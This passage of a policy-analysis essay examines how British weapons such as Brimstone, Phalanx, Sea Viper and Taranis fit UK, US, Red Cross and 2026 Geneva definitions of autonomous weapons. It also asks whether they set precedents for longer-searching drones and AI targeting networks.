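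A rule that the aircraft must not attack without a signal from its operator is the safest for people on the ground, but an enemy could then protect every target by jamming. That creates pressure to let the aircraft continue alone. BAE Systems' *Autonomy is changing the shape of future warfare* now presents autonomy as a way to keep drones effective "even when manual control is blocked". For a fixed shelter at a known position, a commander could approve that specific target before take-off, much as with a cruise missile. For vehicles, the commander could approve in advance only a type of target within an area. The aircraft would then resemble Brimstone in radar-only mode, except that it could search for an hour instead of a few seconds.

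### The five questions and the verdict

In the table, an empty cell means that the public record has no answer.

| Question | Planned combat mission | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the target, and what did they know? | Planners chose the kind of object; the commander would approve one from an image | The commander approved simulated attacks over a closed range |
| What limits did people set? | A box of airspace, fixed points of entry and exit, target criteria | The same; sizes and criteria unpublished |
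| What does the machine decide after activation? | Its path, which objects to propose, the attack run and whether the target is destroyed | The same, with no real weapon |
| Can a person stop it, and in how many seconds? | Before approval, by doing nothing; after approval, unknown | |
| Who answers for the result? | | |

The last row is empty because no officer ever received orders to use Taranis against anyone. The mission commander would be the obvious person to answer for an attack, but responsibility would also depend on who wrote the target criteria and the rules of engagement. Nobody had to write those for combat.

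Taranis can't be judged against the UK standard of "context-appropriate" human involvement, because the team deliberately chose a context without people. Wiggall explained that because they flew over a "sterile area", they only had to prove that the aircraft would stay inside it. The ground station was also unlike one in service. It held 11 people for one unarmed aircraft: the mission commander, the pilot, two operators, a flight test engineer, a range safety officer and five technical specialists. One commander overseeing four drones at once would have much less time for each image.

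Under BAE's design, a person would decide whether to attack a particular object after looking at it, which is closer control than the UK standard requires. An armed Taranis built this way would probably have met the standard, provided that the commander had time to study the image, could cancel an approval, and knew that a lost link meant no attack. Without the approval step, meeting the standard would have required far better evidence that the aircraft could tell targets apart than BAE or the ministry has published.

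## Whether these weapons count as autonomous under British and other definitions

The Ministry of Defence once called Taranis "fully autonomous", although a person approved its simulated attacks. In 2024 the government told the United Nations that Britain has no fully autonomous weapon systems. By then Britain had for decades owned Phalanx, a gun that can find and shoot down a missile without anyone approving the shot. Whether the 2024 statement is true depends on the definition of "fully autonomous", which British officials have changed.

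The 2022 standard covers weapons that identify, select and attack targets, whether or not they are called autonomous. It covers Brimstone in radar-only mode, Phalanx in automatic mode and any automatic mode Sea Viper may have. The label does affect what Britain has promised not to own, which weapons need extra review in the United States, and what a future treaty would regulate.

### "Automated" and "autonomous" in British doctrine

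The ministry's 2011 and 2017 doctrine reserved "autonomous" for machines that understand the purpose behind their orders. The 2017 text, which Watts quotes, described fully autonomous weapons as having "the ability to understand higher-level intent" and deciding what to do without human oversight. If ordered to protect a convoy, such a machine would have to decide for itself whether to attack an ambush, block a side road or turn the convoy back. The ministry classed Phalanx as automated, meaning that it only applies rules people have written for it.

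The distinction helps in predicting what a weapon will do. Engineers can list in advance the conditions under which Phalanx will fire, which nobody could do for a machine that interprets its commander's wishes. But such a list doesn't show that a person chose the target. In 1989 the gun on USS El Paso fired at falling wreckage and hit another ship. It was probably following its rules, but nobody had chosen the wreckage as a target.

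Under the doctrine, a drone that searched for tanks and fired at them without asking anyone would also not have counted as autonomous, because it would not understand why its commander wanted the tanks destroyed. Yet under the 2011 doctrine, which Article 36 quotes at length, an aircraft firing on the basis of its own sensor data would be "entirely legal" if its controlling system properly applied the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. The ministry thought that judging proportionality would probably require artificial intelligence, which it expected in less than 15 years, by 2026. It considered a degree of autonomous operation "probably achievable now" against easily distinguished targets with little else around, and named Brimstone as a source of useful data. It evidently saw the missile as a step towards autonomy, whereas an RAF handbook had called it "fully autonomous"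 in 2007.

Watts objected that the 2017 wording set a standard machines might never meet, and that it differed from the definitions many other states used. Under that wording, any government, including Britain's, could truthfully say it had no fully autonomous weapons.

### The circular definition of 2024

The UK government's *Input to UN Secretary-General's Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, submitted in 2024, dropped the test of higher-level intent. It defined fully autonomous weapon systems as weapons that operate "without context appropriate human involvement or outside of human responsibility and accountability". Britain had none, it continued, and had no intention of developing any. Combined with the 2022 policy, the argument runs like this:

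1. A fully autonomous weapon is one that operates without context-appropriate human involvement.
2. The ministry lets no weapon operate without context-appropriate human involvement.
3. Therefore Britain has no fully autonomous weapons.

The claim that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons adds nothing to the claim that British weapons meet the UK standard of human involvement. Phalanx in automatic mode, for example, is fully autonomous only if it fails the standard, in which case Britain has owned a fully autonomous weapon for years. Nobody needs to examine a weapon to make the first claim, but anyone disputing it has to show that a British weapon lacks the required human involvement. The ministry has not published the threshold needed to show this.

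Definitions of this form can still be useful. A dealer who says he sells no unroadworthy cars also relies on a standard, but a buyer can check the cars against the published limits for tyres and brakes in Britain's annual MOT test. The buyer would learn much less if the dealer decided what "roadworthy" meant for each car and kept those decisions to himself.

Under the submission, human involvement must give enough control to satisfy the ministry's policies, its ethical principles and the law of armed conflict. The policies and principles are the ministry's own, so the law is the only outside check, and a court could find that a commander had broken it. However, as Article 36 pointed out in 2013, existing law does not explicitly require meaningful human control of each attack, so a lawful attack could still involve too little human control.

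The words about responsibility exclude even less. Elsewhere in the submission, officials say that human responsibility for using a system "cannot be removed", whatever its level of autonomy. If so, no weapon can operate outside human responsibility, unless officials meant the wording to cover cases where nobody can establish who gave the order.

The definition also concerns how a weapon "operates", while the claim concerns which weapons Britain "possesses". A captain who switches Phalanx to automatic against an approaching missile, watches the tracks and then switches it off is closely involved. If the captain leaves the same gun on all day with nobody at the console, it operates without that involvement. Read literally, the definition would make the gun fully autonomous only in the second case, so whether the ship possesses a fully autonomous weapon would depend on how the crew uses it.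 The ministry could reply that misuse doesn't change what kind of weapon the gun is, but it would then need a definition based on the kind of weapon rather than how it is used.

In an undated answer on Parallel Parliament, the ministry repeated that Britain has no fully autonomous weapon systems, then promised human involvement "when deploying autonomous weapon systems". The ministry seems to accept that Britain may deploy autonomous weapons, and to use "fully autonomous" only for the ones it considers unacceptable.

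### The American and Red Cross definitions

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article on the law of armed conflict, gives the predominant definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human input. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, contains a version of this definition. A weapon that selects and engages targets by a rule about speed and heading qualifies, even if it has no intelligence.

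Under the US directive, a weapon that can select and engage targets by itself is still autonomous even if an operator can stop it. The directive calls such weapons "operator-supervised". Those that defend crewed ships or bases against sudden attacks by missiles and other objects do not need the senior-level review that other autonomous weapons must pass. Phalanx in automatic mode fits this description closely. The Pentagon regards it as an acceptable kind of autonomous weapon, whereas British doctrine did not class it as autonomous.

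The directive also covers "guided munitions that are capable of automated target selection" (annotated text, CNAS 2023). Missiles that find their target after launch can still count as semi-autonomous. The directive relies on their crews' tactics to make it likely that only operator-selected targets are in the seeker's view when it starts to search.

US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress. The Service also uses "human in the loop" as another name for semi-autonomous weapons and counts "fire and forget" missiles among them. An American official could therefore say that a missile has a human in the loop even though nobody approves its choice of target or can call it back after launch.

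The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon by two "critical functions", selecting and attacking targets. This definition includes weapons that attack only objects. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes missiles, tanks, military radars and warships as much safer targets for autonomous weapons, because they are military by nature. By contrast, a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry only civilians by the time a weapon strikes it. The ICRC therefore wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose target profile represents people, and to restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature.

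Brimstone could comply with that restriction when searching for tanks but not when searching for Boston Whalers, which become military objectives only through their use. Phalanx's radar measures speed and heading, which do not show whether an aircraft is military, so a crew could comply only by keeping automatic mode off when a civil aircraft might fit its target profile.

### The wording adopted in Geneva

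States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on arms considered indiscriminate or excessively injurious. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025) links the limited progress partly to disagreement over definitions. A group of government experts adopted an agreed description on 4 September 2026, though some accounts give 5 September because the talks ran past midnight. The text is non-binding, and a campaigner complained that states had diluted it in the last hours, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

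Paragraph 25 of the group's report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as at least one weapon and other technology "operating together". The combination must be "capable of" carrying out a deadly attack, from identifying and selecting the target to engaging it, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The lawyer Aurel Sari quotes this description in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

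A weapon still fits this description if a person determines a set of potential targets or their characteristics in advance. As Sari explains in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines*, people always do some of the identifying before launch, because they choose the criteria, build the target profile and decide how close a match must be. If that work counted as intervention, hardly any weapon would be autonomous.

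Under British policy, the work of designers, testers and planners counts towards human involvement, but under the Geneva text, setting a target profile does not count as intervention. Britain can therefore own weapons that fit the Geneva description and still consistently deny having any fully autonomous ones.

The description does not cover a weapon when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have themselves determined the specific target or "specific group of targets". This exception applies when a soldier holds a laser on a truck, or when an air warfare officer orders a missile fired at one numbered track.

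Sari also doubts that anyone can always say in advance where a system begins and ends. If a destroyer fired automatically at a drone that only a frigate's radar had detected, the radar would arguably be part of the autonomous weapon system for that engagement and might need a weapon review. The group's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, thought the phrase "operating together" meant the same as the older "functionally integrated", which had required a closer connection.

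The table applies each definition to the modes with the least human involvement. The Sea Viper column assumes that the system has an automatic mode, which the navy has not confirmed.

| Definition | Brimstone, radar-only | Phalanx, automatic | Sea Viper, automatic | Taranis, as designed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK doctrine, 2011 and 2017 | No: it compares echoes with a stored signature | No: it follows preset rules, so it is "automated" | No: its software would apply rules that people had entered | No: it planned its own path but nothing suggests that it understood intent |
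| UK submission, 2024 | Depends on the search area and how old the crew's information is | Depends on who is watching and how long the mode stays on | Unknown: the limits on such a mode are not public | Probably not: a person would approve each attack |
| US directive | No if the crew selected the group; yes if the missile looks for a class | Yes, of the operator-supervised kind | Yes: it would select and fire after activation | No: a person accepts the target first |
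| Red Cross | Yes: a radar match selects the vehicle and leads to the strike | Yes: the computer selects and fires | Yes: the software would select and fire | No: the commander makes the choice |
| Geneva, 2026 | Yes, unless the crew determined the specific group | Yes: it can kill without an operator's intervention | Yes: an Aster can destroy a crewed aircraft | No: it had no weapon; an armed version able to skip approval would count |

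### Brimstone against a column and against a class

The example of a crew that fires at a column of ten tanks is close to one that Norway used in Geneva. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the talks, Norway's delegate suggested on 1 September that "that convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road" would be a specific group, even though nobody had singled out the individual tanks. Vehicles would not form such a group merely by being the enemy's.

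According to another unofficial United Nations transcript, the Chair recorded a similar understanding on the closing day. A specific group could be a particular formation that the personnel had identified. A weapon would still fit the description if it were given a category or class "within which the system itself determines which objects to identify, select and engage". A Brimstone fired at a column its crew has found therefore comes under the exception, but one sent to look for any armoured vehicle in a set area does not.

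The missile's radar can recognise a class of vehicle but not the particular column the crew chose. If another column with similar radar echoes drives into the search area, the missile may attack that one. The crew's choice determines what the missile hits only if nothing else in the search area fits the profile. If the crew watched the column until launch, the search area can be short. If they last saw it ten minutes before launch, a column driving at 30 km/h could be more than 5 km from that point when the missile arrives. If the crew sets a search area long enough to allow for that, they are in practice ordering an attack on any tank on that stretch of road.

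Several delegations saw this weakness. According to the United Nations transcript for 31 August, Ireland called the exception a loophole because an operator's assessment of the target degrades the longer a system operates and the farther it travels. Brazil wanted the exception to depend also on when and in what circumstances the weapon attacks. The United Kingdom suggested the wording "circumstances of the engagement" and the United States "timing of attack". Singapore answered that nobody can determine the exact circumstances of an attack, only anticipate them. China said that weapons triggered by their victims have existed since the First World War and that their users never know the moment of engagement. It argued that a strict timing condition would classify many non-autonomous weapons as autonomous.

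Bangladesh and others preferred "group of specific targets" to "specific group of targets", so that a person would have to determine each target in the group. A crew firing at a column could hardly have met that condition without identifying all ten tanks. In an explanation on the closing day, the Chair kept "specific group of targets" and addressed who had determined the group, but not how long before the attack they had done so.

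At Sebha in 2011, NATO had located a concentration of armoured vehicles before the crews fired, so the attack probably comes under the exception. The size of the search areas would settle the question, but it has not been published. Even if the exception applies, it covers only that attack, while the main description concerns what a system can do. A government could not sensibly exempt Brimstone from testing because its next target was a well-observed column. The prudent course is to treat the missile as covered by the main description and to use the exception only when judging a particular attack.

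### Whether "loss of life" includes a gun that shoots down missiles

Cruise missiles have no crew, so Phalanx could seem to fall outside a description that requires an engagement "that results in loss of life" when it destroys one. States with defensive guns might well prefer that reading, and the drafting history gives it some support. The main sentence of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025) did not mention killing, but delegations discussed adding "with lethal force" in the final week, and Greece called lethality "a crucial element".

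Belgium and Denmark feared that the addition would exclude weapons that ought to count. Denmark noted that the law on means and methods of warfare has no criterion of lethality. Switzerland suggested plain "force" as a compromise. But under a sub-paragraph of the December draft, a weapon still counted even if it could be used only to damage objects or cause injury. States that disliked the emphasis on killing insisted on keeping this sub-paragraph.

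The Chair's closing explanation goes against the narrow reading. He recorded that the words "is capable of" govern everything that follows, "including the manner of engagement". On that reading, the assessor asks whether the weapon can kill without an operator's intervention, not whether a particular shot does. Phalanx can, since its rounds killed the navigator of USS Iwo Jima and in automatic mode it can engage a crewed aircraft. An Aster missile could also kill an aircraft's crew. A device that can only catch drones in a net might fall outside the definition, though falling wreckage could make even that doubtful.

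The British delegation appears to have helped bring about this result. Japan's delegate credited the United Kingdom with explaining that "lethal force" would not limit the scope to weapons that cause loss of life, and Germany, Norway and Canada supported a British proposal to keep the word "can". If Japan's account is right, British diplomats argued for a reading that includes the guns on British warships. The ministry does not seem to have acknowledged this publicly.

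A defensive purpose does not exclude a system from the description either. The Chair recorded that the description does not depend on what a system was designed for or on its "primary function", and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals to base it on either. This departs from the view in early campaigns against such weapons. Blanchard and Goussac recount that Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic, when they called for a treaty in 2012, treated automatic close-in defences as a sign of more autonomous weapons to come. In Geneva, these defences became examples of autonomous weapons.

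According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final report of the talks requires human control and judgement for compliance with international law, but leaves out earlier references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Turkey put on record that it did not read the report as ruling out autonomous functions "for self-protection and navigation" within limits that a person had authorised. That interpretation would clearly favour automatic guns on ships.

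States could still exempt such guns later. The December 2025 draft allowed for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems", and Turkey's closing statement indicates that paragraph 25 remains open to future understandings. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that states have since agreed to spend two years developing an instrument. An exemption on the American model would need to restrict targets as well as purpose, because otherwise it would also cover automatic guns that fire at crewed aircraft and boats, where the case for human judgement is strongest.

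## Whether the UK treats these weapons as precedent for newer ones

British officials have mostly avoided presenting an existing British weapon as a model for newer ones, which would be awkward for a government that denies owning any fully autonomous weapon. They more readily endorse autonomous engagement in certain kinds of situation, such as a fast attack on a ship, than they endorse particular weapons. Most claims that Phalanx or Brimstone sets a precedent come from others.

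### What officials have said about the four weapons

Few official statements discuss any of the four weapons as a step towards others, and most of those are old. The ministry came closest to endorsing the idea in 2011, when its doctrine named Brimstone as a source of useful data for future autonomous attacks. In 2017 its doctrine named Phalanx but called it automated. That label excluded the gun from the debate about autonomous weapons, so the ministry was not approving an autonomous weapon, and it has since withdrawn the document. Ministers promised that people would control any successor to Taranis. The navy has named the officer who ordered a Sea Viper launch but does not appear to have mentioned an automatic mode.

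The ministry's current policy endorses circumstances for autonomous engagement rather than particular weapons. Phalanx closely fits both the hypersonic attack scenario the ministry described in 2022 and the "high-speed defensive air system" in the government's 2024 reply to the Lords, but ministers named no weapon in either case. The Lords had asked them to demonstrate that AI-enabled weapons would work under enough human control to comply with the law of armed conflict. The government answered with a general list of controls: testing, risk management and operator training before use; targeting procedures, set parameters and monitoring during use; and reports, investigations and system updates afterwards. It could have illustrated such controls by explaining how a captain limits Phalanx, although ministers could fairly reply that the gun contains little they would call AI.

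Ministers' answers in Parliament are no more specific. The answer on Parallel Parliament that denies Britain has fully autonomous weapons gives no example of what it does have. In June 2025 an MP asked whether the rules on autonomous weapons were adequate. Luke Pollard, then armed forces minister, replied that compliance with humanitarian law was essential "as we look to use more" AI-enabled weapons, according to Westminster Brief. This wording places autonomy in the future. Watts criticised the same habit in the 2022 policy, where the ministry wrote of "introducing elements of autonomy" into weapons although British air defences had contained them for decades. Treating autonomy as new makes it harder for officials to rely on their long experience of it.

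The clearest exception came in late May 2026, when Al Carns, then armed forces minister, spoke to a reporter after a drone industry summit in Riga. According to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*, he said that Britain already had weapons with a good deal of autonomy, including missiles that could "fly forward and identify targets and strike them". He did not name a missile, but of the four weapons only Brimstone in radar-only mode fits the description. Carns was arguing that commanders must be able to take people out of the loop, so he was using existing weapons to make the idea look familiar. No other minister seems to have come so close to citing precedent, and he did it in an interview, not in a policy document.

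Others have drawn the inference more freely. One witness to the Lords inquiry, in evidence published by UK Parliament, defined autonomous weapons to include air defence systems on warships, protective weapons on tanks and even landmines. That definition brings existing weapons into the debate without approving of them. A questioner in the same inquiry went further, saying that in a purely defensive battle at sea, where following the law is relatively straightforward, "you could have almost full autonomy", according to UK Parliament's transcript. But the questioner was summarising arguments for witnesses to discuss, and the committee did not adopt the sentence as a finding.

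American diplomats openly cite existing weapons as precedent. In a passage Watts quotes, they told the United Nations experts that there had been "substantial State practice" in using autonomous functions in weapons for decades. Watts thinks British policy has moved in line with Washington's, but the British statements contain no equivalent claim. Britain accepts that fast defence at sea can justify more autonomy, but it has not published a list of weapons to support that position.

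### The case for precedent

Supporters of treating these weapons as precedent can point out that Phalanx has protected British ships for decades and that none of the accidents of 1989, 1991 and 1996 involved a British gun. Britain also supports an approach under which this history would count. In March 2023 it co-sponsored draft articles meant to prevent autonomous weapons that "by their nature" cannot be used in line with humanitarian law, and two months later it joined 51 other states in acknowledging that the law already prohibits some weapons. If a crew can use a weapon lawfully year after year, that weapon is not unlawful by nature, and a new weapon that works the same way should not be either.

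This is a sound argument about the type of weapon, but a weaker one about any particular use, because the navy has not published how many hours its guns have spent in automatic mode. A clean record would be much stronger evidence after thousands of hours near friendly aircraft than after a few short periods in empty ocean.

Weapon reviews add some support, assuming that the ministry's lawyers completed one for each weapon in service. None appears to be public. The government told the Lords that reviewers look at whether a weapon can work properly "for its designed purpose", so a favourable review covers one weapon used for that purpose. The government also said that lawyers should look again when an update materially changes a system. If a software update can mean that Phalanx needs a new review, the old one can hardly clear a drone that merely resembles Phalanx. Reviewers can still reuse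 the reasoning, for example on how small a missile's search area must be for its attack to be acceptable.

The older weapons' limits are the most useful thing to copy. An engineer who designs a new drone can give it a start-search point, a stop-search point and a self-destruct distance because Brimstone has all three. An officer writing orders for an automatic gun on land can start from Phalanx's minimum speed and then ask which local aircraft fly faster. Treating the old limits as minimum requirements makes new weapons safer, and a project team then needs a reason to leave one out. A team could also treat precedent as permission, reasoning that Britain has allowed a machine to choose targets before and so may allow it again, but this gives no guidance on which features have to stay the same.

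### Whether practice has already lowered the bar

Anyone who treats the older weapons as precedent assumes that the older practice was good enough to copy. Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss, scholars of international relations, gave reasons to doubt this in their 2022 book, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*. Watts brought the argument to the Lords, saying that research suggests the operation of existing weapons "has already shaped" what people consider appropriate human control. Bode and Watts's findings on air defence are also part of the argument.

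1. As air defence systems took over more of the work, their operators turned from controllers into supervisors.
2. Armed forces kept using the systems and treated whatever the operators could still do as sufficient.
3. That level of control became the measure for the next weapon, although no parliament or treaty conference had chosen it.

Some British evidence is consistent with the idea that existing weapons shaped the standard. The ministry wrote the standard in 2022, after the three weapons now in service had joined the armed forces, and the standard allows all three. It accepts "operational parameters" in place of live supervision, and Brimstone needs that option in radar-only mode. But the standard would look the same if the weapons had been well controlled all along and the ministry had simply described good practice.

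Officials do not appear to have answered the argument in public, but one reply from British history is that practice has sometimes raised the level of control rather than lowered it. The rules in Afghanistan kept the radar-only Brimstone out of use until the RAF had paid for a laser seeker, and over Iraq in 2016 crews had to identify each target by eye. Bode and Huelss could respond that those rules applied to particular campaigns, and that the general standard, written later, requires less than either did.

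Another reply appeals to necessity. When a missile will hit a ship in seconds, sailors may die unless the ship fires automatically, and accepting less control in that case does not commit anyone to accepting it elsewhere. This reply works only while the case stays separate, and the UK Government blurred it in 2024 when it gave two examples that might warrant more autonomy, "an at-sea engagement, or use of a high-speed defensive air system". Because of the "or", an engagement at sea seems to qualify even if it is slow and offensive, such as an attack on small boats. The government may not have intended this, but its wording illustrates how an exception made for missiles can spread to targets with crews.

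A third reply is that the November 2024 version of the written rules requires involvement that achieves meaningful human control. Critics will want to know whether any project has had to change because of this requirement.

The argument is most convincing when it explains how older weapons can become precedent without anyone saying so. Its claim that the standard for human control has fallen is harder to establish, because nobody measured how well earlier operators understood what they were shooting at. A parliamentary committee can still use the warning by asking, whenever an official cites an older weapon, whether anyone ever decided that it had enough human control or whether people merely grew used to it.

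### Changing one feature at a time

An older weapon is a precedent for a newer one only if the newer one shares the features that made the older one acceptable. The best precedents to start from are Phalanx firing at a missile over open sea and Brimstone searching for a tank column in an empty desert.

None of the four British weapons has a target profile that represents people, so British practice contains no precedent for one. A tank's shape is good evidence that it is military, but a human shape could belong to a soldier, a medic, a shepherd or someone surrendering. If Brimstone's seeker matched human figures instead of tanks, a recent picture of the area would help only if everyone in it was a fighter, and even then it could not show who had surrendered since. There is a precedent in Ukraine, where the Saker Scout drone uses computer vision to find and strike infantry as well as 47 preset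 categories of military equipment, the Financial Times reported. In a London lecture in December 2025, a senior British military official warned that "machines are already hunting humans" in Ukraine. That is a reason to prepare defences against such weapons, but it does not make Brimstone an example of one.

The government itself says that less autonomy is appropriate in a town than at sea or in the desert. The desert precedent would fail in a town even if the missile never mistook a car for a tank, so the usual explanation, that a town holds more objects the machine could mistake for a target, is incomplete. Brimstone's radar checks whether an object is a tank, but not whether a family is sheltering behind the next wall. When RAF crews hit tanks in a narrow alley in Libya in July 2011, a person could look at the houses first and choose the moment. In radar-only mode, the missile would have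 accepted the same tanks as targets without regard to the houses.

**From a fixed profile to a trained classifier.** Brimstone compares echoes with a stored signature and Phalanx tests speed and heading, whereas a trained classifier is software that has learned from many examples to sort images into categories such as "tank" and "lorry". Nobody can list in advance everything a classifier will accept, so testers have to estimate its errors from samples, which makes the choice of samples critical. The Lords committee warned that real-world data for training such weapons is limited in quantity and quality. Britain has since gained access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, on 24 August 2026, which lets it train military AI on battlefield data (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026, *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*). Software trained on data from Ukrainian roads might still perform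 badly on the coast of Cyprus.

A classifier may also do some things better than the older weapons. Brimstone's radar could not tell a school bus from a pickup in Afghanistan, and a camera with good software probably could. Even if the new weapon is better, the old evidence is irrelevant to it. Each later round of training can also change what the software accepts as a target. The Lords asked for thresholds that would trigger a new weapon review. The government promised a review after "material changes" but did not say how much retraining would be material.

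When a missile flies at a ship, its course is some evidence that it is hostile, and the crew cannot choose when to respond. An attacker can normally choose the time and place, and wait for better information, so Phalanx is not a precedent for attacking vehicles. Brimstone is a precedent, but it was justified as a way to spare crews the minutes under enemy fire that marking each tank with a laser would take. That reason is weaker when the attacker is a cheap drone whose operator is far from the fighting. Jamming can still prevent a person from approving the attack, but it does not make the attack as urgent as stopping a missile 12 seconds from a ship.

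### An hour of searching against 44 seconds

Flight time is the feature most likely to change in newer weapons, since drones can stay in the air far longer than missiles. A drone that searches for vehicles for an hour flies roughly eighty times as long as Brimstone does in the 44-second illustration.

The table compares the missile and the drone, using the same lorry at 60 km/h as before. The comparison uses three invented figures: the missile checks five civilian vehicles on its way, the drone meets them at the same rate, and each weapon wrongly accepts one civilian vehicle in 1,000 as a target.

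| | Brimstone, 44 seconds | Drone, one hour | How many times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance a lorry can cover during the flight | 0.73 km | 60 km | 82 |
| Area it could have come from | 1.7 km² | 11,300 km² | 6,700 |
| Civilian vehicles checked | 5 | 409 | 82 |
| Chance of wrongly accepting at least one | 0.5 per cent | 34 per cent | 67 |

The second row assumes that the lorry could drive in a straight line in any direction. Roads make the real areas smaller, but the area from which someone could arrive still grows with the square of the time, so eighty times the time means several thousand times the area. A Brimstone crew can look at everything within a kilometre of the search area just before launch, but nobody can check an area the size of Lebanon. After an hour, the operator's knowledge of who is in the search area is therefore almost useless unless somebody has updated it.

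The last row matters most when real targets are scarce. If a tank appears in the first minute, the drone attacks it and the search ends. If no tank appears, the drone keeps checking civilian vehicles until it runs out of fuel or attacks one by mistake. To reduce this risk to the missile's half a per cent, the drone's software would have to wrongly accept only about one civilian vehicle in 80,000 as a target. Trials would need hundreds of thousands of civilian vehicles to show this, since a run of 80,000 without an error could easily be luck.

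The figure of eighty also understates how much longer the drone searches than Brimstone does. Brimstone spends most of its 44 seconds flying to the search area, and it would cross a search area 5 km long in about 11 seconds. An hour is more than 300 times as long.

The longer flight may help the drone identify each vehicle better. Brimstone has only about four seconds between detecting a tank and hitting it, whereas a slow drone could circle a vehicle for half a minute, look at it from several sides and let it go if the identification was uncertain. With a working link, it could also send a picture to a person. But the human decision behind the search grows older during the flight, and better identification does not make up for that, because the software cannot confirm that the reasons for attacking tanks in that valley still hold.

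A possible remedy is to limit a drone's permission to attack to a short time, as with Brimstone. If an operator had to look at the area and renew the permission every two minutes, the hour would become 30 short searches, and a lorry could travel only 2 km between looks. If the enemy jammed the link, the permission would lapse and the drone would have to stop searching. It would then lose much of its value in the conditions for which armed forces want it, so the pressure to do without renewal will be strong.

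Long searches also weaken geographic limits, because a box on a map protects people only while the weapon can track its own position. If the position error of a drone without satellite signals grew by a steady 2 km an hour, another invented figure, the drone would be 24 metres out after 44 seconds and 2 km out after an hour. A similar error may have occurred on 7 May 2026, when two Ukrainian drones accidentally struck an oil facility in Latvia. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times that the Latvian military was discussing a theory that the drones were aimed at a Russian oil facility and locked on to the Latvian one by themselves, possibly after jamming disrupted them. If the theory is right, the Latvian facility matched the drones' target profile but was outside the intended area.

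### Fire Shadow

Britain came close to fielding Fire Shadow, a loitering munition halfway between Brimstone and the hour-long drone. A group of companies led by MBDA, the maker of Brimstone, built it. According to Watts, the British Army wanted an "all-weather, 24-hour" system for precise long-range attacks and chose the group's design in 2007 for the assessment stage. The companies built an unspecified number and tested them in Britain and Sweden between 2008 and 2011. The army planned to send Fire Shadow to Afghanistan in 2012 but dropped the plan because of doubts about its technical reliability. It never entered service, and the ministry recorded its cancellation in the 2017–18 accounts, with a loss of £95 million.

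The planned deployment shows that the ministry was willing to send a loitering munition to war, but it shows much less about human involvement. Watts does not describe the operator's role. If the rules that had kept radar-only Brimstone out of use in Afghanistan still applied in 2012, operators would have had to watch every Fire Shadow until the end of its flight, and the deployment would have been a precedent for letting weapons loiter for long periods under supervision.

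The army gave up on Fire Shadow for technical, not ethical, reasons, so the ministry never had to decide how long such a weapon could search by itself, or over what area. The project therefore does not prove that Britain accepts long autonomous searches. British forces later ordered the American Switchblade 300, whose operator has to approve each strike. If an order counts as precedent, this one is a precedent for requiring that approval.

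### Ministers, targeting networks and Geneva in 2026

Carns's interview is the main evidence that someone in government wanted to go further. He told the Financial Times that he always insisted on a human in the loop, but that the forces needed to be able to "take the human out of the loop when required" because Britain's adversaries would not care about having one. He insisted that this was consistent with government policy and that Britain would stick to its strict rules. A Spanish news agency, in Swissinfo's *Reino Unido estudia usar armas autónomas que pueden disparar sin intervención humana*, interpreted his words as a hint that attacks without a human in the loop were already happening, and thought it unclear whether they marked an official change.

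Press accounts made the change look larger than it was. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), for example, reports that British officials are considering whether to lift a requirement that humans always choose targets. The written standard has no such requirement, since it accepts limits set in advance. Carns's general rule was stricter than the policy, and his exception brought him back towards it. He could therefore claim consistency, provided "out of the loop" meant without approval of each shot and somebody had set adequate limits.

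His reason is harder to reconcile with the policy than his conclusion. An enemy's lack of scruple bears mainly on one of the government's contextual factors, the threat, because it may mean faster or more numerous attacks. It does not help a commander judge whether a drone can distinguish a tank from a bus. Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer at Utrecht University, told the newspaper that no British commitment explicitly bans taking people out of targeting decisions. She warned that doing so could put "significant pressure" on the legal rules about responsibility, foreseeability and the protection of civilians.

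The same debate has reached systems that find targets for other weapons, such as Asgard, an army programme that uses AI to speed up the finding and striking of targets. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the ministry named 26 companies to work for four years on the "Decide" part of Asgard's sequence from sensing to striking. The army has used Asgard with two drones that destroy themselves in the attack, the DART 250EW and the HX-2. A person remains in the loop for now, but Drone Wars UK's *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI* cites a newspaper report that the system could technically run without human oversight and that insiders did not rule this out if legal and ethical considerations changed. Asgard's approval step, like that of Taranis, seems to depend on policy.

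In May 2025 the ministry announced the Digital Targeting Web, a larger network that connects sensors, "deciders" and weapons across all the armed forces. It promised a first working version in 2026 and the full web in 2027. *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, a study by the London defence think tank RUSI, reports that the aim is to sense, decide and strike by 2030 "at a pace that overwhelms adversaries". Its eight key recommendations cover matters such as funding, skills, common standards and testing at realistic scale, but none sets out how long a person should have to consider a target.

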